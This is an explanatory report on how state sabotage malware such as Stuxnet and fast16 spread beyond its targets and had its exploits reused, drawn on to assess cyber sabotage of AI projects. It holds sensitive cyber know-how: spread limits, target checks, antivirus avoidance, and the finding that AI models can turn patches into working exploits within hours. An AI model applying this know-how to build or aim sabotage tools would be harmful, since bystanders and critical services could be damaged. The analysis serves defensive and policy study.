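# Uncontrolled spread and reuse of state sabotage malware, and what it implies for cyber sabotage of AI projects

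## How state malware spreads beyond its target and gets reused

Sabotage malware is software meant to damage, disrupt or falsify the working of a target, rather than spy on it. States have used it against factories, companies, power grids and communications networks. Some of these tools stayed where their makers sent them, but others infected or damaged computers in countries uninvolved in the conflict. Other states or criminals later obtained parts of several tools. The best-known cases involve Stuxnet, EternalBlue and NotPetya. AI projects are a newer kind of target, and this history bears on who else might be hurt, and who else might get the tool, if a state uses software to sabotage a rival's project.

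Strategists now openly discuss sabotaging AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. By September 2026, a former Obama administration official was urging the United States to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Banks, hospitals and emergency services had by then begun to hand work to AI systems running in data centres, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

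### The parts of an attack

Herr's *PrEP* (2014) divides the code of a cyber weapon into a propagation method, one or more exploits, and a payload. The division is useful because each of these can go wrong while the others work as planned.

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to gain entry or control. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do things its maker never intended, such as run the outsider's commands. All large programs contain mistakes, and some of them are flaws of this kind. A flaw that the software's maker does not know about is called a zero-day. Exploits for zero-days are valuable because no repair exists yet, even for owners who keep every program up to date. Attackers do not always need a zero-day exploit, though, because a stolen password may work just as well.

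The propagation method is how the malware reaches the machine. Herr's examples are an infected USB stick and an email with a compromised attachment, which work only if somebody plugs in the stick or opens the file. A worm copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. In a supply-chain attack, the malware arrives through a supplier, for example in a software update that customers trust and install themselves. The choice of method often depends on the target. Many sensitive sites keep an air gap, meaning that they separate their computers from the internet and other outside networks. An attacker usually cannot steer malware once it has crossed an air gap, so the malware has to carry all its instructions.

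The next part, the payload, does the intended harm. It may change the settings of industrial equipment or quietly falsify the results of a calculation. Malware whose payload destroys data or makes computers unusable is called a wiper. The payload is also the main difference between a sabotage tool and a spying tool. Herr's scheme covers both the theft of password files and the deletion of documents, and the same exploit can be used for either. An exploit that an intelligence agency built for espionage can therefore end up in someone's sabotage malware with little alteration.

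Attackers lose control of self-spreading malware when copies travel further than they planned. The author of a worm usually cannot recall it after release, and often cannot see where it has gone. Designers can build in a spread limit, a rule that restricts where, how often or until when the malware copies itself, but its effectiveness depends on how well they understand the networks the malware will enter. For example, a limit that assumes a plant's network is closed can fail if one engineer uses the same laptop in the plant and in an ordinary office.

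A payload gets out of control when it runs on a machine that nobody meant to harm. The usual safeguard is a target check, which lets the payload act only on machines that match the intended target. A check can be so narrow that it matches an arrangement of equipment found at only one site, or so loose that any office computer in a given country would pass. Narrow checks are hard to build because the attacker must first learn exactly how the target is set up internally. The National Academies' 2009 report *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities* lists this heavy demand for intelligence among the differences between cyberattacks and attacks with physical weapons.

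How far the malware spreads hardly affects whether others can reuse its exploit, because an exploit works against a product and the target is only one of that product's users. If the flaw is in a common operating system, then hospitals, shipping firms and the attacker's own ministries run the same flawed code, and whoever learns the exploit can try it on any of them. A payload written for a single factory is almost useless anywhere else, but the exploit that got it into the factory may still be very useful.

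### Infection, direct damage and loss through a supplier

Spillover is infection, damage or cost that falls on parties other than the target. News reports tend to measure it with a single number of computers or dollars, which can combine events that have little in common.

The mildest case is infection without harm, in which the malware reaches a bystander's machine but the target check fails and the payload never runs. Tens of thousands of machines may be infected this way without any of them malfunctioning. But the owner cannot tell from the outside that the code is harmless, so the safe response is to wipe the machine and reinstall everything. Wide infection also makes discovery more likely and leaves copies for others to study. Still, the number of infected machines is a poor measure of damage, and a large count does not prove that there was a disaster.

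Malware can directly damage a bystander when its payload runs on a machine outside the target. This happens if the malware has no target check, or one too loose to tell the target from its neighbours. A worm can also do direct damage without a payload if its copying clogs the network or overloads the machines it passes through.

A bystander can also be harmed when malware damages its supplier, even if no malicious code reaches its own computers. Suppose a state disables a hosting company's servers because a hostile agency rents space on them. Even if the malware hits only that company, as planned, its other customers, such as a pharmacy chain and a town council, lose access to their records. According to the National Academies' report, the indirect effects of a cyberattack usually matter more than the direct ones, while the opposite is usually true of a physical attack. The report also says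 that the direct effects of a cyberattack can often be reversed quickly. The hosting company can restore its servers from backups, but that does not make up for a week of deliveries that a customer has already missed.

Partial damage can be worse for such customers than a complete outage. A well-built system will notice when a supplier's data stops arriving and switch to a fallback, but it may not notice if malware falsifies the supplier's results and the wrong data keeps arriving.

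Loss through a damaged supplier differs from a supply-chain attack, although both involve a supplier. In a supply-chain attack, the malware reaches customers' machines through the supplier, and the customers suffer direct damage if the payload runs there. In the hosting example, the malware stays at the supplier and only the service fails.

Careful design protects third parties from some kinds of harm better than others. A good spread limit keeps the number of infections down. A good target check prevents most direct damage to third parties from the payload, even if the spread limit fails. Neither protects the customers of a damaged supplier. To spare them, the attacker has to know in advance who depends on the target, and often nobody, including the dependents, has recorded this.

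### What others can take from a tool, and how they get it

Reuse means that another actor uses a tool's code, exploit or method. The most literal form is reuse of code, in which someone obtains all or part of the program and runs it, with or without changes. Actors do this mostly to save money. The National Academies' report notes that the cost of cyber weapons is largely in research and development, while the cost of physical weapons is largely in procurement. Someone who copies malware therefore avoids most of its cost and, unlike someone who steals a missile, can make as many further copies as they like.

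Someone who reuses an exploit copies only the method of breaking in. They write a new payload, and perhaps a new means of spread, so the result may look nothing like the original. A criminal group that wants ransom money can use an exploit that works on ordinary office computers, even if it has no use for the original payload, which breaks one kind of industrial machine.

Methods are the easiest thing to reuse, because nobody needs a copy of the malware. Once it is publicly known that malware has crossed an air gap on a memory stick, or entered thousands of firms through a trusted update, other states know this can be done and can set their own engineers to work on it. A shared method is weak evidence of copying, because two teams with similar problems may well find similar solutions. Long stretches of identical code are much stronger evidence, although an attacker can plant them to frame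 someone else.

Theft or a leak can harm a tool's owner more than any other route. An outsider may break into the agency or contractor that holds the tools, or an insider may take them. Either may obtain tools the owner has never used, including exploits for flaws unknown to software makers, and sometimes the programmers' readable source code and instructions.

A victim can capture malware without breaking into the maker's systems. Unlike a bomb, malware tends to remain after it has worked, so every operation risks giving the target a copy of the weapon. The victim usually finds the compiled program, which consists of machine instructions without the programmers' notes, and working out what it does takes skill and patience. However, private security companies do this routinely and often publish what they learn. Makers can make this harder by having the part containing the exploit delete itself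 once it has let the payload in, or by encrypting the payload so that it unlocks only with values found on the target's own machines. Malware that a state plants long in advance for use in a future crisis is especially exposed to capture, since defenders have months or years to stumble on it and the state may never learn that they have found it.

The remaining route is sale by the companies and individual researchers who supply governments with exploits and intrusion tools. A seller may offer the same exploit to several customers, or a customer may pass it on. Governments have tried to restrain the trade by adding "intrusion software" to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral agreement on export controls. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) describes persistent trouble in defining what the controls should cover. This is understandable, since a consultant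 testing a bank's defences may use the same exploit as a spy. *Cyber Weapons and Export Control* (Herr and Rosenzweig, 2015) uses Herr's scheme as a basis for law on making and selling the separate components. Buyers and sellers both prefer secrecy, so the public record probably understates how often tools spread this way.

A contributor to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security affairs, argued that fears about the unintended consequences of cyberattacks may be exaggerated and that the effects may be temporary. The contributor noted that new technologies often inspire outsize fears. The argument has some merit, at least for exploits, because once an exploit becomes public, the software's maker can fix the flaw, and the exploit stops working on every machine that gets the fix. How long the danger lasts depends on how many machines get the fix and how soon.

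### Why a patch does not end the danger

A patch is a software maker's repair for a flaw, and it protects only machines that have it installed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists flaws that attackers have already used, which are the most urgent to fix. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reported that the figures cover more than 13,000 organisations and that the median organisation had 16 listed flaws to fix, up from 11.

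*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), from the security company Qualys, gives a finer count, based on separate instances of the listed flaws, roughly one flaw on one machine. Four weeks after a flaw joined the list, 35 per cent of its instances were still open. About 9 per cent, some 47 million instances, had no prospect of repair. Defenders' median time from detecting an instance to closing it held steady at nine days, but the number of instances grew nearly eightfold in four years, from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. Qualys has a commercial interest in the automated repair that Abbasi recommends, and its figures are not an independent check on Verizon's, because it contributed the same repair records to Verizon's study.

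The nine-day figure probably describes how long a typical instance takes to patch, and the 43-day figure how long an organisation takes to patch its last one, which would explain why they differ. The last ones matter most for reuse, because somebody with a second-hand exploit can ignore the thousands of machines whose owners patched promptly and look for those still unpatched.

Patches also help attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the repaired software with the old version. This used to be slow work for specialists. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. In the paper's own tests, run at the AI company Anthropic, AI models turned some recent patches into working exploits within hours. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker still has to find victims, reach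 them and avoid detection, but defenders have largely lost the weeks they used to have to install a patch. The owners of industrial control systems and medical devices are in the worst position. They often have to wait for a fixed maintenance window, or for a vendor that alone can change the device's software, and some have promised their customers uninterrupted service.

A state that has finished with an exploit can report the flaw to the software's maker, which is probably the best thing it can do for bystanders. But other attackers will be able to study the resulting patch to find the flaw while many machines remain unpatched. The patch fixes only that flaw, so anyone who has the rest of the tool can add a new exploit to it, and the method behind the tool will still work unchanged.

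## Stuxnet: wide infection, narrow damage

In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reported a new worm it had found on computers in Iran. The worm, soon named Stuxnet, carried a payload for Siemens industrial controllers. It was most likely meant to damage the centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. The United States and Israel reportedly built it, a claim CyberScoop still attributed to "independent reports" in July 2025.

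Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers, most of which had no connection to uranium work. No one has confirmed a case of its payload damaging equipment outside Iran. Its makers had put real effort into protecting bystanders, and they limited the payload's damage much more successfully than the infection's spread.

### Why the attackers used a worm

Programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run motors and valves, operated the centrifuges. Engineers write a controller's program on an ordinary Windows computer with Siemens software called Step 7, then connect that computer to the controller to load the program. According to Symantec, the security company whose February 2011 dossier is the main public analysis of Stuxnet, these Windows computers often have no connection to the internet or even to the plant's own network. The makers could not control malware remotely across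 such an air gap, so they built everything the sabotage required into Stuxnet itself.

In Symantec's reconstruction of the attack, which it labelled as speculation, the worm would start on the computer of a contractor or insider with access to the plant. It would then copy itself across the local network and travel by USB stick to a programming computer outside that network. Because the worm could try to spread through every engineer's USB stick, its makers did not have to know which engineer would carry a stick to which machine, as they would have with a single hand-delivered stick. That is presumably why they accepted copying that they could not control.

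Stuxnet spread in three main ways. It moved across local networks using two flaws in Windows, shared folders and a Siemens database program. It spread on USB sticks through a flaw in how Windows handles shortcuts, the small files that point to other files, so opening the stick's folder was enough to run the worm. It also hid in Step 7 project files, which hold engineering work that contractors and plants exchange. Copies on the same network compared versions and shared the newest, so an update could reach machines without an internet connection.

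The makers added these routes over several years. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, traces the oldest known version back to at least November 2007. That version spread only through project files. A version from June 2009 had more routes, and one from March 2010 was the first to use the shortcut flaw. The worm may have been made to spread more aggressively because earlier versions had not reached enough of the right machines, but no public evidence settles the motive. The makers of fast16, another sabotage tool, instead built it to stay inside one network.

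Stuxnet's target check gave bystanders most of their protection. When the worm reached a computer with the Siemens software, it checked how the attached control system was set up. A Siemens spokesman explained, in a news report reposted by the blogger djtechnocrat (2010) in *Siemens*, that the worm looked for particular data blocks, which are stored values in a controller's program. The payload stayed inactive unless the blocks matched, in which case Stuxnet changed the controller's code and hid the change from the operators. In the attack on the centrifuges, the changed code made them spin faster than intended.

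Symantec reasoned that to write a check this narrow, the attackers first needed the plant's design documents, perhaps from an insider or an earlier piece of malware, and then a copy of the equipment to test on. It guessed that the work took five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers. The attackers needed most of the same knowledge for the sabotage itself, not only to spare bystanders, because code that alters motors in a precise way only works on the arrangement of motors it was written for.

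### Limits on each stick, but not on the outbreak

The makers also limited the worm's spread. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers. An infected computer put the worm on new sticks only during the first 21 days of its own infection. The worm was set to stop infecting anything from 24 June 2012, and one of its network routes had an earlier stop date of 1 June 2011.

The worm spread around the world despite these seemingly strict rules, mainly because the cap of three applied to each stick. Every newly infected computer could infect more sticks, each with its own cap of three.

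Suppose that each infected computer passes the worm to just one new stick, and that each stick infects its permitted three computers. The first computer leads to three more, those three lead to nine, and those nine lead to 27. The tenth generation contains 3^10, or 59,049, computers. Adding the earlier generations brings the total to 88,573, even though no stick has exceeded its limit of three.

The size of an outbreak depends on the average number of new machines that each infected machine infects, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number. If it is above one, the outbreak grows until it runs out of machines to infect, and if it is below one, the outbreak dies out and the expected total can be very small. At 0.9, for example, a single infection leads to an average of ten infections, including the first. A cap of three computers per stick permits a reproduction number of three if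 each computer infects one stick, and of 30 if it infects ten. The real figure was certainly lower than these maximums, because many infected sticks are never plugged into an uninfected computer, but the cap did not ensure that it stayed below one.

The 21-day window slowed the spread but did not stop it, because the 21 days restarted on each newly infected computer. Even if every computer had waited until the last permitted day to pass on the worm, ten generations would have taken 210 days, about seven months.

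Copying over a local network did not count against the cap, so one flash drive could bring the worm into an office and the network could then spread it to other computers. Hot Air's *An unprecedented look at Stuxnet, the world's first digital weapon* (2014) quotes a passage from the journalist Kim Zetter's book on Stuxnet about an early example at Neda, an Iranian engineering firm. About two weeks after the worm arrived in July 2009, a Neda engineer wrote on a Siemens user forum that all of his company's PCs were showing the same error in a Step 7 file. He suspected a virus on flash drives, because moving files on a DVD caused no trouble. He was right about the flash drives, but nobody identified the worm for almost another year.

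The stop date was the only limit on the outbreak as a whole, and it came 27 months after the first infection by the March 2010 version. An earlier date would have spared more bystanders but might have stopped the worm before it reached its target. The date also did not remove copies that were already installed. Peter Kleissner, a researcher whose company acquired two of the internet addresses that Stuxnet contacted for instructions, still saw 153 infected machines in 2013 and 2014. Help Net Security's *153 machines still infected with Stuxnet* reported that 47 per cent of them were in Iran. The Register's *Super Stuxnet's SCADA slaves* (2015) reported that six had ties to industrial control systems. The 153 machines were a tiny remnant of the original outbreak, though the count covers only machines that could reach the internet.

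### What the infection data show

Stuxnet tried to contact two web addresses for instructions. In July 2010 Symantec had this traffic redirected to itself, which let it count infections. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Network Information* reported close to 14,000 infected IP addresses within 72 hours. By 29 September the company had recorded about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. The traffic came from more than 155 countries. eWEEK ranked Indonesia second among the early infections, with 18 per cent, and India third, with 8 per cent.

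The true total was probably higher. Computers without an internet connection could not contact the addresses, so the count left out the kind of machine that Stuxnet's makers built it to reach. Iran also disappeared from the figures for new infections on 22 August, most likely because it had blocked the outgoing traffic. Later accounts give a figure of "hundreds of thousands" of infections, usually without a source.

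A second set of data comes from a log stored in the worm itself. Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the computer's name, its network and the time to this log, which it then copied to the next machine. Anyone who recovers a copy can therefore trace its path back to the first infection. By February 2011 Symantec had collected 3,280 different samples, which together recorded about 12,000 infections. All of these traced back to ten initial infections at five organisations, each with a presence in Iran.

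Three years later Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014), based on more than 2,000 files the Russian security company had collected, named the five. Four were Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed, which all did industrial automation work and were likely to exchange files and USB sticks with the plants they served. The fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, the main developer of Iran's centrifuges, though Kaspersky could not rule out another company with a similar name. How the attackers got the worm into these firms is still unclear. The worm first infected Foolad Technic only about twelve hours after its file was created, which Kaspersky thought too soon for delivery by USB stick.

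The ten starting points led to very different numbers of infections. The March 2010 version, which started from a single computer at Behpajooh in Isfahan, accounted for 69 per cent of the infections that Symantec traced. The worm infected that computer on 23 March, and on 24 April it passed from Behpajooh's network to one named MSCCO, which Kaspersky concluded most likely belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. The steelworks had an enormous number of computers and dealt with dozens of other companies. Within two or three months this branch had spread to thousands of systems, and by July it had reached firms in Russia and Belarus.

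The code alone does not account for this. The attackers infected Behpajooh three times, and the worm hardly spread after the first and third infections, although the version used in the third was almost identical to the one that went around the world. Kaspersky attributed the difference to the steelworks. Symantec suggested that the March infection might have begun in a department with looser security, but warned that its samples were a small and possibly unrepresentative share of the total. At Neda, where every PC seems to have caught the worm, the logs show no copy leaving the company.

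The makers released nearly the same worm into similar firms several times, and in most cases it stayed fairly local. If Behpajooh's next contact had been a small workshop instead of a steelworks, Stuxnet might have stayed in Iran for much longer. The makers could test the worm on copies of the controllers, but they could not test how it would spread through the business relationships of their contractors' customers.

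### Did it escape from Natanz?

Many people learned a different story about how Stuxnet got out, from *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* by the New York Times reporter David Sanger (2012), who drew on participants in the American programme. In his account, a programming error allowed the worm to escape from Natanz in the summer of 2010. An engineer's computer was infected while connected to the centrifuges. When he left the plant and went online, the worm did not detect that its environment had changed and began copying itself around the world.

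Sanger said in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that he and his colleagues "had it backward" when they first supposed that intelligence officials had released the worm outside Iran's facilities in the hope of getting it in.

Specialists in control systems objected. Peterson (2012), in *NY Times Stuxnet Article*, wrote on the day of publication that there was something very wrong with the idea of a coding error. Larry Constantine, who had helped to design some of Siemens's programming tools, gave a fuller rebuttal, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2012) reprinted in *Another Stuxnet Post*. Constantine pointed out that the code on the controllers was only the payload. It did not include the parts of Stuxnet that infect computers, so a laptop could not have caught the worm from a controller. He added that the worm could not spread over the open internet.

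Constantine overreached in places, and he conceded that he might have some details wrong. He said that the worm was never widespread, which is hard to reconcile with 100,000 infected computers, and he dated the last version to March 2010 when there was another in April. A reader on Schneier's site replied that the laptop could have caught the worm from the plant's local network instead of the controller. Constantine answered that an engineer's computer is cut off from every network while attached to a controller, but the laptop could still have been infected an hour earlier or later, for instance from a USB stick. His argument shows that Sanger's account garbled the mechanism, but not that the worm never left the plant.

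The infection logs are better evidence. *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets rather than escape from* (Grooten, 2014) reported that Liam O'Murchu of Symantec had concluded from the logs that all the infections originated outside Natanz. *Stuxnet Worm Infected High-Profile Targets Before Hitting Iran Nukes* (Goodin, 2014) noted that Zetter's book also contradicted the escape story. The attackers first infected contractors. Some copies of the worm then reached Natanz, while others spread to the contractors' other contacts. The guess that Sanger discarded was closer to the truth than the one he published, though the attackers picked a handful of companies rather than simply releasing the worm on the internet.

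The logs cover only the copies that researchers recovered, and a copy that began at a contractor could in principle have entered Natanz and later spread back out. Sanger's sources may have had such a copy in mind. But the largest known branch spread from Behpajooh to the steelworks and then onward, which can be explained without an escape from Natanz.

The two accounts have different implications for anyone planning a similar operation. If a bug let Stuxnet out, more careful programming could have contained it. If the worm spread from the contractors, most of the spread came from features that were working as intended. It had to move from a contractor's computer to a customer's plant with no way to identify the right customer in advance, so it reached all the others too. Kaspersky still blamed "certain errors or design flaws" for the wider outbreak, but the logs better fit Symantec's view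 that the attackers may have accepted infections elsewhere as necessary to reach the target.

### What the infections cost bystanders

The best evidence on harm to outside industry comes from Siemens, since the payload could act only through its products. In a statement carried by Control Global's *Siemens Updates News on Stuxnet Virus* (2010), the company said that customers had reported 15 infected plants between mid-July and late August, about a third of them in Germany. It knew of no case in which the worm had affected production. The 15 plants are an undercount, because the figure covers only the first weeks and depends on customers noticing and reporting the worm. But a plant with unexplained damage would have had good reason to call Siemens, so the absence of such reports is stronger evidence than the number of infected plants.

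Even where Stuxnet did no damage, removing it took work. ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, sent analysts to a manufacturing plant in 2010 and found Stuxnet on all of its engineering workstations and on several other machines attached to the control network. ICS-CERT later reported that the team and the owner had to design a removal process in several stages for that particular network. This was harder than cleaning an office PC. An ICS-CERT advisory warned that infections involving Siemens products could be much more complex, and that owners should test any change before making it on a control system. A badly planned clean-up could have stopped a production line that was still running normally.

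Chevron, the American oil company, also found the worm on its network in 2010 but disclosed this only two years later, in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. Rozenshtein (2012) noted in *Stuxnet Infected Chevron* that the worm had apparently done no damage. Mark Koelmel, a manager at the company, still expected the harm from the operation to outweigh its achievements. "I don't think the U.S. government even realized how far it had spread," he said (quoted in SecurityWeek, *Stuxnet Infected Chevron's Network*).

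There is no reliable figure for the total cost of the clean-up. ICS-CERT did not give a cost for its work at the manufacturing plant, and Chevron said only that it had dealt with the infection without incident. If we assume that a technician needed two hours to clean each of the roughly 40,000 infected computers outside Iran, the work would come to 80,000 hours, or about 40 years for one person. Spread over more than 150 countries, that would be a nuisance rather than a disaster, although industrial sites would have needed far longer than two hours per computer.

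### The shortcut flaw after Stuxnet

The shortcut flaw, publicly catalogued as CVE-2010-2568, did more harm when other attackers used it. The exploit suited criminals because it worked on every common version of Windows at the time and the victim only had to open a folder.

Looking back through older malware, Symantec found that a variant of Zlob, a trojan (malware disguised as something harmless), had exploited the shortcut flaw in November 2008, some sixteen months before the first version of Stuxnet to do so. The printer flaw that Stuxnet used on local networks had appeared in a security magazine in April 2009, and the Downadup worm also exploited the other network flaw. Exploits can evidently pass from public or criminal sources to states, as well as the other way. It is unknown whether Stuxnet's makers took the shortcut flaw from Zlob or found it themselves.

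Stuxnet made the flaw widely known. Hardly anyone had noticed it in Zlob. VirusBlokAda described it in a June 2010 report, and Microsoft published a warning on 16 July and a patch on 2 August. According to Kaspersky's *The echo of Stuxnet*, the criminal worm Sality was already using the flaw in July. It generated booby-trapped shortcuts and spread them through local networks. The spying tools Flame and Gauss also used the flaw.

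Kaspersky was still detecting exploits for the flaw more than three years after the patch became available. Between November 2013 and June 2014 it recorded more than 50 million detections on more than 19 million computers, about 190 times the number that Symantec saw infected with Stuxnet. About 64 per cent of the detections were on Windows XP, by then an outdated system, and 42 per cent were in Vietnam, where XP was still common.

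That comparison needs care, because a detection means only that Kaspersky's software noticed the exploit, usually in time to prevent infection. SecurityWeek pointed out that the detections did not all correspond to separate attacks, because of how the exploit works. One computer infected with Sality can leave malicious shortcuts in a shared folder and trigger detections on every machine that opens it. On the other hand, the figures include only Kaspersky's customers, and people without any antivirus software were presumably worse off.

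The exploit remained common for years. Of the Kaspersky users who encountered any exploit, 27 per cent encountered this one in 2015 and 24.7 per cent in 2016, according to Packet Storm's *Windows Bug Used To Spread Stuxnet Worlds Most Exploited*. The second most common in both years, an exploit for Android phones, reached 11 per cent and 15.6 per cent. Security Affairs overstated the Stuxnet exploit's reach by reporting the same figures as roughly one in four of all Kaspersky users, many of whom encounter no exploit in a given year.

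Stuxnet was only partly responsible for this. Zlob's authors already knew about the flaw, and somebody else might have publicised it sooner or later. But whoever wrote the March 2010 version knew of a serious hole in nearly every Windows computer and used it instead of reporting it to Microsoft. The worm's spread led to its discovery, which gave criminals the exploit before there was a patch. Iran may have learned more from the attack as a whole, since it later used its own sabotage malware in the Shamoon attack.

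## fast16: sabotage code built to stay inside one network

Nobody has reported a similar outbreak of fast16, or similar reuse of it by criminals. This sabotage tool, compiled in the summer of 2005, falsified the results of explosion simulations, probably in Iran's nuclear weapons work. It is the closest known precedent for sabotaging a computation rather than a machine. Its name surfaced in 2017, in files that a group called the Shadow Brokers had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The security company SentinelOne published the first public analysis, *fast16* (2026), in April 2026, after two of its researchers deciphered a sample with the help of AI.

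SentinelOne's researchers could tell that the code falsified high-precision calculations, but not which ones. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* identified two of the targeted programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, and concluded that the code's makers wanted to falsify simulations of nuclear detonations.

### How it falsified a simulation

The programs LS-DYNA and AUTODYN calculate how materials behave under violent forces. Engineers use LS-DYNA to simulate car crashes, but it began in the 1970s at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Weapons designers can use such programs to estimate whether explosives around a uranium core will squeeze it enough to start a chain reaction. A country that cannot test a device without being noticed depends heavily on these estimates.

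A driver, a component that runs deep inside Windows, carried out the sabotage. Whenever someone started a program, the driver checked the program's code against a table of 101 rules as the computer read it from disk. If the code matched a version of the simulation software that the rules covered, the driver inserted its own instructions into the copy in memory, so the engineers ran an altered program that looked like their usual one.

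The simulation ran normally until the density of the material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre (g/cm³), when the inserted code began to reduce the calculated pressure. Symantec describes three versions of this step. In one, the reduction grows linearly from zero at 30 g/cm³ to 99 per cent at 60. The pressure would be about 3 per cent too low at 31 g/cm³ and 10 per cent too low at 33, so a graph would show no sudden jump. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, describes much smaller changes, in the fifth or sixth significant digit.

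Accounts differ on how the engineers would have interpreted the results. In Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the journalist Kim Zetter writes that the false pressure values were meant to convince them that a working design had failed. The physicist David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told her that reductions of 1 to 5 per cent would probably not have looked unusual. He expected the sabotage to waste time and lower morale, but doubted that the false results would have ended up in real hardware.

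Symantec is less sure whether the results looked like a failure, a false success or an anomaly, but thinks any of these would have delayed the work. When its researchers ran a tampered simulation up to 33 g/cm³, the material came out more compressed than it should have been. That makes sense if the program uses the falsely low pressure in its next step, because a material that pushes back less is easier to compress. An expert might have noticed that the pressure and density did not match.

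The operation may have lasted for years. The rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the targeted software, and the attackers added a group for an older build after they had covered a newer one. Perhaps the engineers blamed the newer build for their odd results and went back to the older one, so the attackers added rules for it. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal. If this explanation is right, the attackers had a continuing source of information about which software their targets were using.

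### Why other users would get correct results

Stuxnet checked how a plant's equipment was set up, whereas fast16 checked, in several stages, what problem the user was trying to solve. Its driver first ignored every program that did not carry the mark of Intel's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program. It then searched the remaining programs for the patterns in its rules. These patterns were rare. When SentinelOne searched a large collection of software from the period, fewer than ten files matched two or more of them.

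The code ran further tests during the simulation. In two of the three versions that Symantec describes, it checked that the user had chosen a mathematical model for high explosives, waited until a certain quantity in the simulation had risen to five times its starting value, and then looked for a density of 30 g/cm³.

The density test probably protected bystanders more than any other check. Uranium metal normally has a density of about 19 g/cm³, and even osmium, the densest element under ordinary conditions, stays below 23. According to Symantec, uranium can exceed 30 g/cm³ only under the shock of an implosion weapon. A car maker's crash simulation contains no explosives, and its steel stays near 8 g/cm³. A mining company's blast simulation would pass the test for explosives, but the rock would never come close to the required density. Both companies would get correct results even with the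 altered program in memory.

Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis of the code published before Symantec's, supports this. It found that the payload returned values below a threshold to the simulation unchanged. Reversemode could not identify the unit of these values and guessed, apparently wrongly, that the malware was meant to falsify the strength of materials. But the constants listed in the analysis include 19, close to uranium's normal density, and 48 and 60, which are among the densities Symantec later published.

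Some doubts remain about how narrow the check was. For the third version of the tampering, Symantec mentions no test for explosives, only an input value between 30 and 65, and does not say what that value measures. SentinelOne had also named PKPM, a Chinese program for structural design, and MOHID, which models water systems, as possible targets, so Antiy warned of bridges and dams built on false calculations. Symantec's findings make that unlikely, since nothing in a bridge or a dam is as dense as compressed uranium. However, Zetter Zero Day reports that the code may target one more program, which the researchers could not identify.

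The check would also have matched any country's laboratory, including an ally's, if it simulated the implosion of uranium on a supported version of the software. Only the limit on the code's spread protected such a laboratory.

### Why it copied itself, and where it stopped

An engineer who doubts a result can repeat the calculation on another computer, and a different answer would begin to reveal the sabotage. SentinelOne concluded that the makers turned fast16 into a worm to prevent this, because if it infected the whole facility, every computer would give the same false result.

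Stuxnet had to spread beyond the networks it infected because it copied itself to get from contractors to the plant. fast16 was already inside its target network when it began to copy itself, so spreading further would have served no purpose.

Before copying itself to another computer, fast16 checked that the computer's address was in a range reserved for private networks or on the same local segment as its own. Routers on the public internet do not forward traffic to private addresses, so the worm could not spread over the internet to unrelated networks. The published analyses also do not describe it copying itself by USB stick or project file. Unless an operator forced it, fast16 stayed off any computer with one of 18 security products. This was presumably to avoid detection, but it would also have reduced the number of infections.

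The address rule limited the size of the whole outbreak, unlike Stuxnet's cap, which applied to each USB stick. However quickly fast16 copied itself, it would have no computers left to infect once it had spread through the network.

That ceiling could be higher than the word "local" suggests, because the largest private range contains about 16.7 million addresses and many organisations use private addresses to link offices in different cities. An infected laptop taken to a partner's office might also have started a new outbreak there, since the published analyses mention no test of whether a computer was still at its original site. SentinelOne found that the program had room for several spreading modules but that the known sample contains only one, so other versions may have spread in other ways.

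Because fast16 spread only locally, the attackers had to get it into the network themselves. Zetter Zero Day describes the target as a secure environment behind an air gap, and nobody has published how the first copy got in. An attacker without an insider or some other way in could not have used such a tool.

### Who made it, and when

The idea that the United States or an ally made fast16 is an inference. The leaked NSA file lists drivers that the agency's operators might find on a computer they had broken into, with advice meant to prevent clashes with other states' operations. The advice for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". The NSA evidently knew of the tool and did not want its operators to interfere with it, but that does not prove that the agency built it. Zetter thinks the makers were probably the United States, Israel or another ally. Antiy treats the tool as American.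 It praises SentinelOne's technical work but argues that publishing it in April 2026 served American psychological warfare in the Middle East.

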